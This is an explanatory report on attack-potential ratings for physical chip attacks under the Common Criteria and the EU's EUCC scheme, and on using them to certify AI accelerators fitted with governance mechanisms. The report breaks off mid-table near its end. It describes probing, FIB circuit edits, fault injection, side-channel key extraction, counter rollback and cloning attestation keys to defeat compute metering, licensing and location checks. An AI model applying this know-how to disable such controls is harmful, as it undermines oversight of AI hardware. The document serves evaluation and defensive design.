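# Attack-potential ratings for physical attacks on chips, and their use for AI accelerators

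## Physical attacks on chips and the system that certifies resistance to them

An attack-potential rating scores the effort needed to attack a security product. An evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment that the attack needs, and a higher total means fewer attackers could carry it out. The method comes from the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. European certification bodies and the smartcard industry wrote their own version, the JIL smartcard table, for the chips in bank cards, passports and similar devices. The table is now part of the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria.

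AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, may soon need such a rating too. Researchers have proposed adding functions to these chips that report or limit how their owners use them. An owner who wants to get rid of such a function can attack it with the tools that criminals use on bank cards.

### Ways into a chip

Security chips keep cryptographic keys where ordinary software cannot read them. A physical attack bypasses the software and targets the chip itself. Invasive attacks touch or alter the circuit, non-invasive attacks work from outside on an intact device, and semi-invasive attacks remove the packaging but leave the wiring alone. Specialists use these terms loosely. For example, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's text of the smartcard table, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), classes laser fault injection as semi-invasive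 in one passage and as invasive in the next.

An invasive attack starts with removing the package, the housing around the silicon. The attacker dissolves it with acid, etches it away with plasma or mills it off. The chip must often still work afterwards, because later steps need it to run. Layers of wiring cover the front of a modern chip, so attackers also thin the silicon on the back and go in from there.

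Once the silicon is exposed, the attacker can probe it by placing a very fine needle on an internal wire and recording the signal, such as a key moving from memory to the processor. Some wires are too small or too deep for a needle, but a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that cuts and deposits material finely enough to rewire circuits, can bring a buried signal to the surface. It can also cut the line from a sensor that would have raised an alarm, or force a signal to a fixed value. Probing and circuit editing are both invasive, and ENISA notes that they often work regardless of the software the chip runs, so that software countermeasures do not help.

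Fault injection causes an error in a running chip at a chosen moment. A short disturbance of the supply voltage does this from outside the chip and leaves no damage. A laser pulse can hit one small spot, but the attacker must first open the package so that the light reaches the silicon. Skipping one instruction or inverting one test may be enough to make a chip accept a wrong password. Attackers find the right fault mostly by trying settings until something observable happens, then narrowing down the strength, place and timing of the disturbance.

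Faults can also expose keys. In differential fault analysis, the attacker runs the same encryption with and without a disturbance and works out the key from the difference between the two results. ENISA also lists an effect on counters that should only go up: a voltage dip during counting can leave the stored value unstable, and an attacker may then roll the counter back and replay something the chip had already used up.

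Side-channel attacks extract a key by measuring a chip as it runs, without causing an error. A chip's power consumption varies with the data it handles, and an attacker can record it with a resistor in the supply line and a digital oscilloscope. In the statistical form, the attacker records many runs, guesses a small part of the key, predicts how power consumption should vary under each guess, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. Repeating this for each part yields the whole key. The same method works on electromagnetic radiation, which an attacker can pick up from one small region of the chip, and ENISA warns that chips protected against power analysis may still leak this way. In another variant, the attacker first builds a model of the leakage using a copy of the chip whose key is known. These attacks are non-invasive and usually leave the device undamaged.

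Real attacks combine these families. An attacker may disconnect a sensor with a FIB so that they can complete the attack with a laser or a power measurement. ENISA's catalogue also covers attacks on test functions, random-number generators and software. A laboratory must consider the whole catalogue for each product but need not carry out every attack.

### Who does what in an evaluation

*Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), a tutorial from the French national cybersecurity agency, describes how a developer, an evaluation laboratory and a certification body carry out a certification. The developer sends the laboratory product samples and documentation, which at the higher levels includes design files and source code. The laboratory studies them, looks for vulnerabilities, attacks the samples and writes a technical report. The certification body, often a government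 agency, uses this report to check every step and issues the certificate if everything is in order. The developer pays the laboratory for its time and, in some countries, also pays the certification body.

The laboratory's paying customer therefore wants a pass, and the certification body acts as a check. Under ENISA's rules, the evaluators must justify each value in a rating, and the developer may challenge it before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

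The developer writes a document called the security target, which defines what the laboratory tests. It names the target of evaluation, meaning the product or part of the product under test, and lists the security functions the developer claims, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the level of assurance. Where the users of a class of products have agreed on common requirements, they publish a protection profile, which the security target can refer to. In Lomne's example, a biometric passport, the claimed security functions include confidentiality of the holder's data and protection against cloning, and the issuing country has to follow rules for its keys and border checks.

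Much depends on how the developer draws these boundaries. According to Japan's IPA, the agency behind that country's guide to vulnerability assessment, a technical flaw does not count against a product if nobody can exploit it while the stated assumptions hold, or if it compromises none of the functions in the security target. For example, if the developer claims nothing about availability, an attack that only stops the product from working is not a vulnerability. The first exemption is risky for a chip that has to enforce restrictions on its own owner. A developer could assume that trustworthy staff guard the data centre, and nearly every attack described above would drop out of the evaluation while the certificate remained valid.

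According to IPA, a product with a known vulnerability still passes if exploiting that vulnerability takes more attack potential than the required level covers. The laboratory's time is also limited. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level of vulnerability analysis, and between one and three for software on an already certified chip.

### What the AVA_VAN levels demand

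The Common Criteria grade vulnerability analysis on the AVA_VAN scale, from 1 to 5. The product must resist attackers with basic attack potential at levels 1 and 2, enhanced-basic at level 3, moderate at level 4 and high at level 5. Makers of security chips work at the upper end of the scale. For example, iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant hardware platforms such as those in payment cards, covers only levels 4 and 5.

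Buyers more often see another scale, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. These grade the depth and rigour of the whole evaluation, which consists mostly of checks on documents, development sites and functional tests. EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, so a smartcard maker who wants a higher AVA_VAN level adds it separately and advertises "EAL4+". The plus sign may stand for AVA_VAN.5 or for a different addition.

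Boswell (2012), the technical manager of an evaluation laboratory, wrote in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* that EAL4 might not mean quite the same for a smartcard as for a larger product. He added that most types of product were moving down to EAL2, except smartcards and payment terminals. EAL2 requires resistance only to attackers with basic attack potential. An AI accelerator evaluated as ordinary computer hardware could therefore earn a valid certificate that provides almost no evidence of resistance to attacks with a laser or focused ion beam (FIB).

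### How the smartcard industry got its own table

Smartcard evaluation began under ITSEC, the European criteria of the early 1990s, which merged with Canadian and American criteria in 1996 to form the Common Criteria. The accompanying methodology, the CEM, uses one general table to rate attacks on any IT product, and smartcard specialists found it too coarse. Merle explained why in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, on behalf of the group that wrote the replacement. Researchers were attacking smartcards intensively, the state of the art was moving fast, and powerful attacks were not necessarily expensive. Card issuers also needed a distinction that the CEM does not draw, between the effort of devising an attack and the effort of repeating it once someone has published instructions.

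The group was the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), an informal circle of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Its members wanted laboratories in different countries to reach comparable results. The Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), through which European certification bodies publish their common rules, later took over managing the work, and the experts became the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). The version history in Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) goes back to at least July 2002. According to Boswell, by 2012 smartcards held over 500 certificates, by far the most of any product category, and the international committee that manages the Common Criteria had taken ISCI and JHAS as its model for other technologies.

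Industry still leads the group. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* page, the director works for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, and Eurosmart, an industry association, runs the group's operations. Companies whose products are rated therefore help write the rating rules. Certification bodies, laboratories and end users also belong to the group, and Boswell argued that such a community has to include all the players, even competitors, to solve real problems. Outsiders can do little to check the outcome, because the public document describes each attack only in general terms and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed examples.

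The table entered EU law with the EUCC, a certification scheme that the European Commission adopted in January 2024. Certification is voluntary, and the scheme builds on a framework that 17 member states already used, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*. An annex lists the technical documents that laboratories and certification bodies must apply, including the smartcard table.

Version 2 of the table is now in force. It follows version 3.2.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), dated 8 December 2025, added version 2 to the annex for certifications that begin on or after 29 December. Evaluations already under way may keep to the earlier version. A February 2025 draft of version 2 carries a notice that the text is not yet binding, but the regulation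 has superseded that notice, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) page now lists the final text as applicable. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and software, also uses this method to rate attacks outside formal certification.

The regulation now also requires ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate, so anyone can look up what a developer has claimed and assumed. It lists the protection profiles that the Commission recommends, but none is for an AI accelerator. The closest is for a secure subsystem in a system-on-chip, a protected block that shares the silicon with ordinary processors. That profile belongs to the smartcard domain, and a developer could build a governance mechanism as such a subsystem.

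### Governance mechanisms and the owner as attacker

A governance mechanism is a function in or beside an AI accelerator that reports, limits or licenses its use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early case for these mechanisms. Its core proposal, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or licence were out of date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes each of the main types.

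Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about itself. To show that it runs approved firmware, the chip measures the firmware and signs the result with a secret attestation key. A regulator then checks the signature with the matching public key. CNAS reports that Google already uses on-chip functions to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

Metering counts the work a chip does. A meter might count clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and give a usable estimate of the operations in a training run. A developer could use a signed total to prove that a run stayed below a legal reporting threshold.

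To verify a chip's location, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near, and measurements from several servers narrow down where it is. An exporter could use this to show that chips have stayed in the country they were licensed for.

An operating licence unlocks the chip for a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the issuer signs each licence for a single device and numbers it, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Intel already sells access to some chip functions through licences.

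Each of these fails if the owner gets inside the chip. An owner who extracts the attestation key can sign any statement. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the owner could load the key onto a second chip, which then answers the location servers from the permitted place while the first chip works somewhere else. ENISA's catalogue includes an attack on counters that would threaten licences, because an owner who could roll back the stored licence number could reuse an old licence. A FIB edit to the right wire might stop a meter from reporting.

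Chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues write that with governance mechanisms, "the users themselves could be attackers". The owner keeps the chip in a private building, controls its power supply and can work on it undisturbed. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

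Smartcards are a closer match to AI chips than most computer hardware is, which is the best reason to borrow their rating table. ENISA's rules assume that the attacker has obtained samples and can analyse them without a time limit. But in one of ENISA's examples, the issuer deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. A regulator of AI chips would lack this safeguard, because an owner who is attacking the chip would not report a loss.

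Designers can try to make up for this in the hardware. A tamper-evident chip or enclosure keeps traces of an attack, which helps only if inspectors can get access to examine it. A tamper-responsive one reacts automatically, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. Most experience with these defences comes from small, low-power devices. O'Gara and colleagues found that engineers had not yet tested them extensively on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts.

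A government that wants to rely on such a chip needs a measure of how hard it is to break, and the smartcard table is the most developed one available. What score should an AI accelerator with a governance mechanism have to reach? At what point does the score stop being informative because the attacker is a state laboratory with permanent staff and its own equipment?

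## How an attack is turned into a score

To rate an attack, an evaluator first works out the whole path, from obtaining a chip to extracting its key or disabling one of its functions, and then rates all the steps together. The evaluator assigns points for five factors, which are time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment, and for a sixth if the laboratory used special test versions of the chip. The evaluator scores the factors twice, once for devising the attack and once for repeating it, and adds up all the points.

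ENISA sets these values for smartcards and similar devices under the EUCC. The last column gives the sum for an attack that needs the same level in both phases:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than one day | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Less than one week | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Less than one month | 3 | 6 | 9 |
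| | More than one month | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| | More than four months (exception) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | * | * |
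| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | – | – |
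| | Restricted | 2 | – | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – | – |
| | Not practical (known secrets only) | * | – | – |

An asterisk for any factor means the attack would be of no practical use to an attacker, and puts the attack in the highest band whatever the other factors add up to.

### Devising an attack and repeating it

Identification covers all the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds on the target, including building any equipment. Exploitation means carrying out the attack on another copy of the chip. ENISA's rules assume that a different attacker does this by following a step-by-step script. If the first attacker has found the right spot and moment for a laser pulse, the script contains both, and the second attacker does not have to search for them. Repeating an attack therefore often takes less time, skill and inside knowledge than devising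 it.

ENISA describes this full sharing of information as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their discoveries to themselves. The assumption fits governance mechanisms better, because a company that owns thousands of accelerators could devise an attack on a few of them and then give its own technicians instructions for attacking the rest.

Laboratories often estimate the exploitation points without repeating the attack. They can also stop partway through identification. If an experiment reveals some bytes of a key, the evaluators have to explain how an attacker would get the rest, for instance by trying every combination, but they don't have to do it themselves. They must also show that the attack reaches something the chip is supposed to protect and that an attacker could realistically complete it.

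The first team to try a new type of attack may spend months developing the method, while later teams can reuse it on other chips. Under ENISA's rules, this development effort adds points to the score only until a date that the certification body sets and other bodies then adopt. A chip's score can therefore fall after that date even if the chip has not changed.

If identification exposes a master key that all the devices share, exploitation generally earns no points, because the script then contains the key and the attack doesn't need to be repeated. ENISA's example is a master key in read-only memory, which the attacker reads out and decrypts.

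Under this rule, an attack on a shared key would need the top level on almost every factor to reach the highest band. That band starts at 31 points, and the identification column adds up to 32 at most, leaving aside asterisks, special samples and extra points for packages. An AI accelerator designer who wants a high score therefore has a strong reason to give each chip its own attestation key.

### Time and expertise

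The time rating reflects how long the attack would take, which can differ from how long the laboratory spent on it. Evaluators rarely attack one product for more than three months. To award the points for more than four months, they need measurements they can extrapolate from, for example how many more power recordings a stronger countermeasure would force an attacker to make. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to run tests beyond the planned ones.

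Time beyond four months adds no points until the attack becomes "not practical", meaning too slow to be useful. That limit depends on what the attacker gains. If a card holds a key that works across a whole payment system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. ENISA suggests three to five years if a general limit is needed, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time. For an accelerator, the comparable period would be how long its use is worth restricting.

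Rating an attacker as expert rather than proficient adds three points in identification and two in exploitation. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts settings as a tool's manual describes. An expert can implement an attack from a newly published paper, devise a new one, or adapt a complex attack to an unfamiliar countermeasure. Experts must also understand the algorithms and hardware involved. However, skill in operating equipment can be enough on its own. ENISA counts someone who can run a focused ion beam station as an expert even if the attack is simple and well known.

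The laboratory decides borderline cases individually. An attack with complete instructions may still require an expert if it is very hard to carry out, and one that departs only slightly from published instructions may require only a proficient attacker. If the laboratory has a ready-made procedure that outsiders lack, the rating must still reflect how hard the attack would be for them.

When an attack needs several skills, the evaluator rates expertise by the highest level required. For example, an attack that needs a proficient programmer and an expert in fault injection is rated "expert". Evaluators use "multiple expert" only for rare attacks that need experts in clearly separate fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

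### Grades of secrecy

The knowledge factor measures how well the developer protects the information that an attack needs. How hard the information is to understand does not matter here. ENISA's grades are:

- Public: anyone can easily find the information, or the developer gives it to any customer.
- Restricted: the developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Sensitive: only particular teams at the developer have it, on secure systems that evaluators have checked. Outsiders need a specific contract and a need to know.
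- Critical: only teams with a strict need to know have it, on premises built to prevent and detect attacks. Outsiders may consult it only while the developer keeps control of it.
- Critical+: only a few individuals know it. The design data are so large, and the software for reading them so specialised, that even someone with an insider's help would probably be noticed before extracting anything useful.
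- Not practical: only highly secured computer systems hold it.

Critical+ information should leave the developer's premises only in exceptional cases, so reviewers usually have to go there to see it. The developer must consult the certification body before sharing it with anyone outside. Auditors visit the sites to check that sensitive and critical information is adequately protected. Showing information to authorised laboratories and certification bodies does not lower its grade.

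ENISA counts every organisation involved in development and production as part of the developer, including a subcontractor that makes the chip's masks. A company that designs AI accelerators and has them made elsewhere would therefore need the manufacturer to protect the design as well as the company itself does.

Knowledge normally adds no points in exploitation, because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs to know. Almost all the points for secrecy therefore come from identification, and a leak can remove them.

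### Samples and the "not practical" limit

An attack may require several chips because it works on only some of them, destroys some before it succeeds, or needs measurements from many copies. ENISA rates how many samples the attacker needs, taking into account how hard they are to obtain. If the developer has declared the package part of the target, the effort of opening it can add points under this factor.

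The number of samples at which an attack becomes "not practical" depends on n, the number of devices the manufacturer expects to build. For identification, the limit is n/(1+(log n)^2), rounded down, or 2,000, whichever is lower. For exploitation, it is n/(1+(log n)^3), rounded down, or 500, whichever is lower.

ENISA calculates the sample limits for a product with 20,000 devices. The base-10 logarithm of 20,000 is about 4.30. Its square plus 1 is 19.5, and dividing 20,000 by that gives a limit of 1,025 samples for identification. Its cube plus 1 is 80.6, which gives a limit of 248 samples for exploitation. An attack that needs that many samples in either phase automatically goes into the highest band.

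For a product with only 1,000 devices, the limits fall to 100 samples for identification and 35 for exploitation. The identification limit reaches its cap of 2,000 samples at roughly 45,000 devices, and the exploitation limit reaches its cap of 500 at roughly 53,000, so the caps would apply to any accelerator made in large numbers.

These limits are plausible for bank cards, because a criminal would struggle to collect hundreds of them for a single attack. But the owner of a large data centre may already have thousands of identical accelerators and could sacrifice 500 of them without having to collect them first, though this would be expensive.

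### Equipment and its price limits

ENISA uses the purchase price of each instrument, new or refurbished, as the main guide to its category:

| Purchase price | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Computer, simple oscilloscope, voltage-glitch station, high-end graphics card |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | Laser station, microprobing station, chemicals and plasma for opening packages, low-end FIB |
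| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end FIB, high-end scanning electron microscope, reverse-engineering workstation |

An attack can cost less than these prices because attackers can sometimes rent the equipment. A laboratory might charge a few thousand euros for a day on a machine that costs a million. ENISA therefore lets the evaluator reconsider the "bespoke" category for equipment that attackers can rent. Limited availability can also raise the rating, for example if the manufacturer controls who may buy a tool.

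For equipment, as for expertise, the evaluator normally enters only the highest category. If different steps need clearly different specialised test benches, the benches together count as bespoke. Benches for side-channel and fault attacks are usually too similar to count as bespoke, and using both adds just one point. Complex analysis software that is not for sale can count either as bespoke equipment or as extra time and expertise, and it adds no further points for exploitation.

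ENISA also notes that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least moderate, but the points do not always add up to that. Suppose an expert devises an attack in less than a month using a high-end FIB, which counts as bespoke, with public information and only a few samples. That scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 5 for equipment, a total of 13. If a proficient attacker can then repeat the attack in less than a day with specialised equipment, exploitation adds 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. The total is 22, three points short of moderate.

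### Open samples and known secrets

Evaluators have months for work that a determined attacker might spread over years. To save time, the developer can give them an open sample, a copy of the chip that runs any test software or lets them switch off protections. The developer can also give them a sample with known secrets, which keeps its protections but has a key the evaluators know or can choose, so they can tell immediately whether an attack has recovered it.

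In a fault attack, an evaluator may have to try many combinations of beam width, energy, position and timing to find a weak spot. A normal chip might disable itself after a few attempts, but on an open sample the evaluator can scan the whole surface with a test program, pick the most promising spots and then try them on the real product.

A real attacker would have to steal such a sample or get one from an insider. The evaluator therefore rates the attack twice, once as an attacker without special samples would have to do it and once as the laboratory did it. The second rating includes added points for how closely the developer guards the samples. The lower total is used as the score. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not.

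A hypothetical fault attack shows how open samples affect the rating. Without an open sample, devising the attack requires an expert (5), more than a month (5), restricted information (2), between 30 and 100 chips (2) and specialised equipment (3), a total of 17 points. Exploitation adds 9, which brings the rating to 26. With an open sample, the expert needs less than a month and fewer than ten chips, which lowers the total by four points. If the developer guards its open samples as sensitive, using one adds five points and the total is 27, so the attack keeps its rating of 26. If customers can get open samples under a non-disclosure agreement, using one adds two points and the rating falls to 24.

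The evaluator takes the lower total except when the attack would be impractical without the special sample, the sample is not public, and the developer formally declares that users cannot reach the function in question on ordinary devices. In that case, the evaluator rates the attack as "not practical". If the developer later changes the declaration, the laboratory must reassess the product.

Products already on the market can undermine this protection. ENISA defines a "sibling product" as one that shares features with the target but has fewer countermeasures or more functions. An attacker could buy one and practise on it instead of an open sample. The developer has to analyse this risk, and the points fall if a suitable sibling is available. Chipmakers who sell an unrestricted version of an accelerator alongside a governed one would face this problem.

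### From the total to an AVA_VAN level

| Total points | Chip withstands attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN level passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential | 4 |
| 31 or more | High attack potential | 5 |

The successful attack with the lowest total determines the result. Suppose a laboratory finds three successful attacks on a chip, rated at 34, 28 and 22. The chip passes AVA_VAN.3 but no higher level. If the developer blocks the 22-point attack, the lowest total becomes 28 and the chip passes AVA_VAN.4.

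The band names are easy to misread because they describe the attackers that the chip withstands. If an attack on a chip scores 28 points, the chip is safe from attackers with moderate potential but not from those with high potential.

The EUCC also uses "high" in a second sense, as the name of an assurance level. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, explains that this level covers AVA_VAN levels 3 to 5, and that "substantial" covers levels 1 and 2. A chip with an EUCC certificate at level "high" may therefore have a known attack worth only 21 points, so buyers need to check the AVA_VAN level itself.

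A residual vulnerability is a known attack rated above the required level. The damage such an attack could do does not affect the certificate, because attack potential measures only the attacker's effort. Sweden's certification body says in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that evaluators need to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next category up, because they would typically not recognise more demanding ones.

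### A power-analysis attack, rated step by step

Thiebeauld (2015), in *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, published a worked example. The attacker extracts a complete AES encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis of its power consumption. The values he used still match the table:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one month: 3 | Less than one day: 3 |
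| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26. If this is the easiest attack, the chip withstands attackers with moderate potential and passes AVA_VAN.4. Thiebeauld sets the requirement at 31, the threshold for AVA_VAN.5, so the chip falls five points short.

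A countermeasure could close the gap by slowing the attacker down. If devising the attack took a little over a month, the identification score would rise by two points. If repeating it took between a week and a month, the exploitation score would rise by three. Together, these increases would bring the total to 31. The developer could also add three points without changing the chip, by protecting the design information as Critical+ instead of Critical.

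If the critical design information leaks to the public, the six points for knowledge disappear and the total falls to 20. The chip drops two bands, from moderate to basic, and passes only AVA_VAN.2, even though the circuit, the equipment and the attacker's skill have not changed.

The score is even lower if the extracted key is a master key shared by all the chips, because exploitation then adds no points. The total is 17 points if the design is secret and 11 if it is public, and 11 is below the lowest band.

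A Polish evaluation laboratory's rating of a software product depended even more on secrecy. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) used a different table, made for software, and scored the attack at 29 points, above the table's top threshold of 25. Eleven of those points were for critical knowledge, because the evaluators had read the source code to find weaknesses. If the source code had been public, the same attack would have scored 18.

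Secrecy may be a poor basis for protecting AI accelerators, because a chip with a governance mechanism has to stay secure for years in the hands of an owner with a strong motive to obtain the design. If the laboratory discloses the points for each factor, a buyer can recalculate the score with knowledge of the design set to public to see how much of it would remain after a leak.

### Problems with adding the points

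The levels within each factor are rankings. An expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, but skill and time have no common unit that would make this difference three times as large as the difference between a day and a week. Adding the points nevertheless treats points from different factors as interchangeable. The Common Criteria acknowledge the basic difficulty in a passage that Boswell quotes, which aims for objective and repeatable results "even if there is no absolute objective scale".

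The total is best treated as an index that sorts attacks into bands. A score of 30 does not mean twice the effort of a score of 15. The points could be read as rough logarithms, since in the identification column going from an hour to a day, from a day to a week and from a week to a month adds one point each time. But these steps are uneven, multiplying the time by 24, 7 and about 4. Adding logarithms also amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, whereas an attacker's costs for staff, machines and samples add up.

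Sharp boundaries are another problem. An oscilloscope that costs €9,900 counts as standard equipment, but one that costs €10,100 counts as specialised. If the attack needs it in both phases, that €200 difference adds four points, which is the width of the entire enhanced-basic band. At the upper end, by contrast, large differences in score may not change the rating, because everything from 31 points up falls into one band, although the factors can add up to more than 70.

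The factors also depend on each other. ENISA expects the ratings for expertise and equipment to be consistent, because few people can operate the most advanced machines and an attacker may have to hire the operator together with the machine. An attack with a high-end FIB therefore gets five points for the machine and five for its operator, although a single rental contract might provide both.

An attacker's knowledge also affects how long an attack takes. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, describes an attack on an AES implementation that the French cybersecurity agency had published with several layers of protection against power analysis. Preliminary tests with up to 100,000 measurements had found no sign of leakage. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked it using the open source code, and while preparing the attack they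 also knew the random numbers that the protections rely on. With fewer than 2,000 measurements and equipment worth a few thousand euros, they narrowed the 128-bit key down to fewer than 2^32 candidates, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Without this knowledge, the attack is much harder because the attacker can no longer take on each layer of protection separately, and the difficulties multiply. But in the smartcard table, a piece of critical information gets six points in identification whether it saves a few hours or makes the whole attack possible. Evaluators can correct for this by also raising the time and expertise ratings for an attacker who lacks the information, but only if they can estimate how such an attacker would manage.

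Azouaoui and colleagues propose starting from the worst case. The laboratory would first attack the chip with every advantage, including full design knowledge, control over the keys and, where possible, countermeasures switched off. It would then remove these advantages one by one and assess how much harder the attack gets. They argue that this worst case is easier to define than the "best practical adversary", because opinions differ on what is practical and change over time. For a chip that must withstand attacks by its own well-funded owner, such a test would show a regulator how much of the security depends on the attacker's ignorance, which the total score does not reveal.

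### How much depends on judgement

Evaluators who agree about an attack can still disagree about the levels to assign. Malacario and colleagues, who work at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, call the general Common Criteria method for vulnerability analysis too generic, abstract and subjective. Because evaluators interpret the factors differently, their study of 20 vulnerabilities used only ratings by the same evaluator. They tried to predict the attack-potential band from CVSS, a widely used severity score for software flaws, and got 12 of the 20 right. The sample is small and covers various IT devices rated with the general table, so the study does not measure how much smartcard laboratories disagree.

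A developer who challenges a rating before certification has a reason to argue for more points. In the power-analysis example, the chip needs five more points to pass at AVA_VAN.5. Reclassifying the second attacker as an expert would add two, and raising the knowledge rating to Critical+ would add the other three. The certification body makes the final decision, but it too must choose between categories whose boundaries are unclear.

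An attack that is rated too high may appear to exceed the required level. Ruiz Gualda (2009) pointed out in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that the developer then does not have to change the product, and its security does not improve. He was criticising the general table, and was concerned that evaluators have limited time and money while outside attackers have much more of both. A laboratory that judges an attack by its own difficulties may therefore overestimate how hard it is for others.

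### The case for the table

The table's supporters need laboratories to put similar attacks in the same band, and experienced attackers to agree with that placement, even if the points don't measure effort exactly. ENISA says that the industry experts behind the values will have to revise them as computing power grows, tools become cheaper and new kinds of attack appear. It also plans to update the price limits regularly. The uneven steps between levels may reflect what these experts have learned from real attacks.

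Certification bodies can also give laboratories reference ratings for known attacks, so evaluators do not have to start from the definitions alone. The Joint Interpretation Library text that ENISA adopted assumes that certification bodies keep ratings consistent within and between countries, along with the date from which a new attack counts as mature. Boswell argued that technical detail and discussion among experts help make ratings consistent, but he still put repeatability first on his list of challenges.

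According to Thiebeauld, the system had greatly improved the security of payment cards, passports and terminals by 2015, and experts could speak "(almost) the same language". He runs a company that works in this field, and his slides give no figures. Still, a shared vocabulary is useful because two laboratories that disagree about a total can find the factor they rated differently and argue about that.

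The table is revised regularly and attacks change while certificates stay in force, typically for five years. Thiebeauld warned that a certificate is valid only for the date of issue. The EUCC provides for reassessment when the threats change. Under the December 2025 regulation, the European Commission expects certification bodies to withdraw the certificate if the product fails reassessment. They may then issue a new one with a different scope.

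The defence is strongest for products similar to those the experts used to tune the table. Thiebeauld stressed that each rating method is specific to a particular technology, and found no active expert committee outside secure chips and payment terminals. Evaluators rating a separate security chip on an accelerator board could draw on decades of experience with smartcards. For a meter or licence check spread across a large AI processor, they would have the same table but few comparable attacks to check their ratings against.

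## How packages and stacked dies change the score

Opening a chip's package can add up to six points to an attack's score. On a smartcard it usually adds none, because the housing comes off easily. An AI accelerator combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, so its maker has a better case for claiming points. The number of points depends on the attacker's route, and the easiest route may add none.

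### When a package counts

ENISA lets the developer decide whether the package, meaning the housing and the way the dies are stacked or joined, is part of the target of evaluation. If the developer leaves it out of the security target, the difficulty of opening it adds no points to the score. Including the package means the evaluation must also consider how the developer protects it during development and production. For an accelerator, this would probably involve the company that assembles the dies.

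The claim only helps against attacks that go through the package. The power-analysis attack described earlier would still score 26 points even in the most elaborate package if the attacker could measure the current from outside. The lowest-scoring attack decides the result, so the package points don't raise it if an attack like this one scores lowest.

The evaluator rates the attack on the chip separately and then adds points for opening the package, under the factor for access to samples. These points cover all the time, skill, tools and destroyed chips that opening the package requires, so the evaluator must not count them again under another factor.

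### Three levels of preparation effort

| Effort | Identification | Exploitation | Sum | Constructions that ENISA names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | Most smartcards; standard plastic packages, attacked from the more accessible side |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | Package-on-package with a glued interposer board; passive mesh; obstructive bond wires; resin casting compounds |
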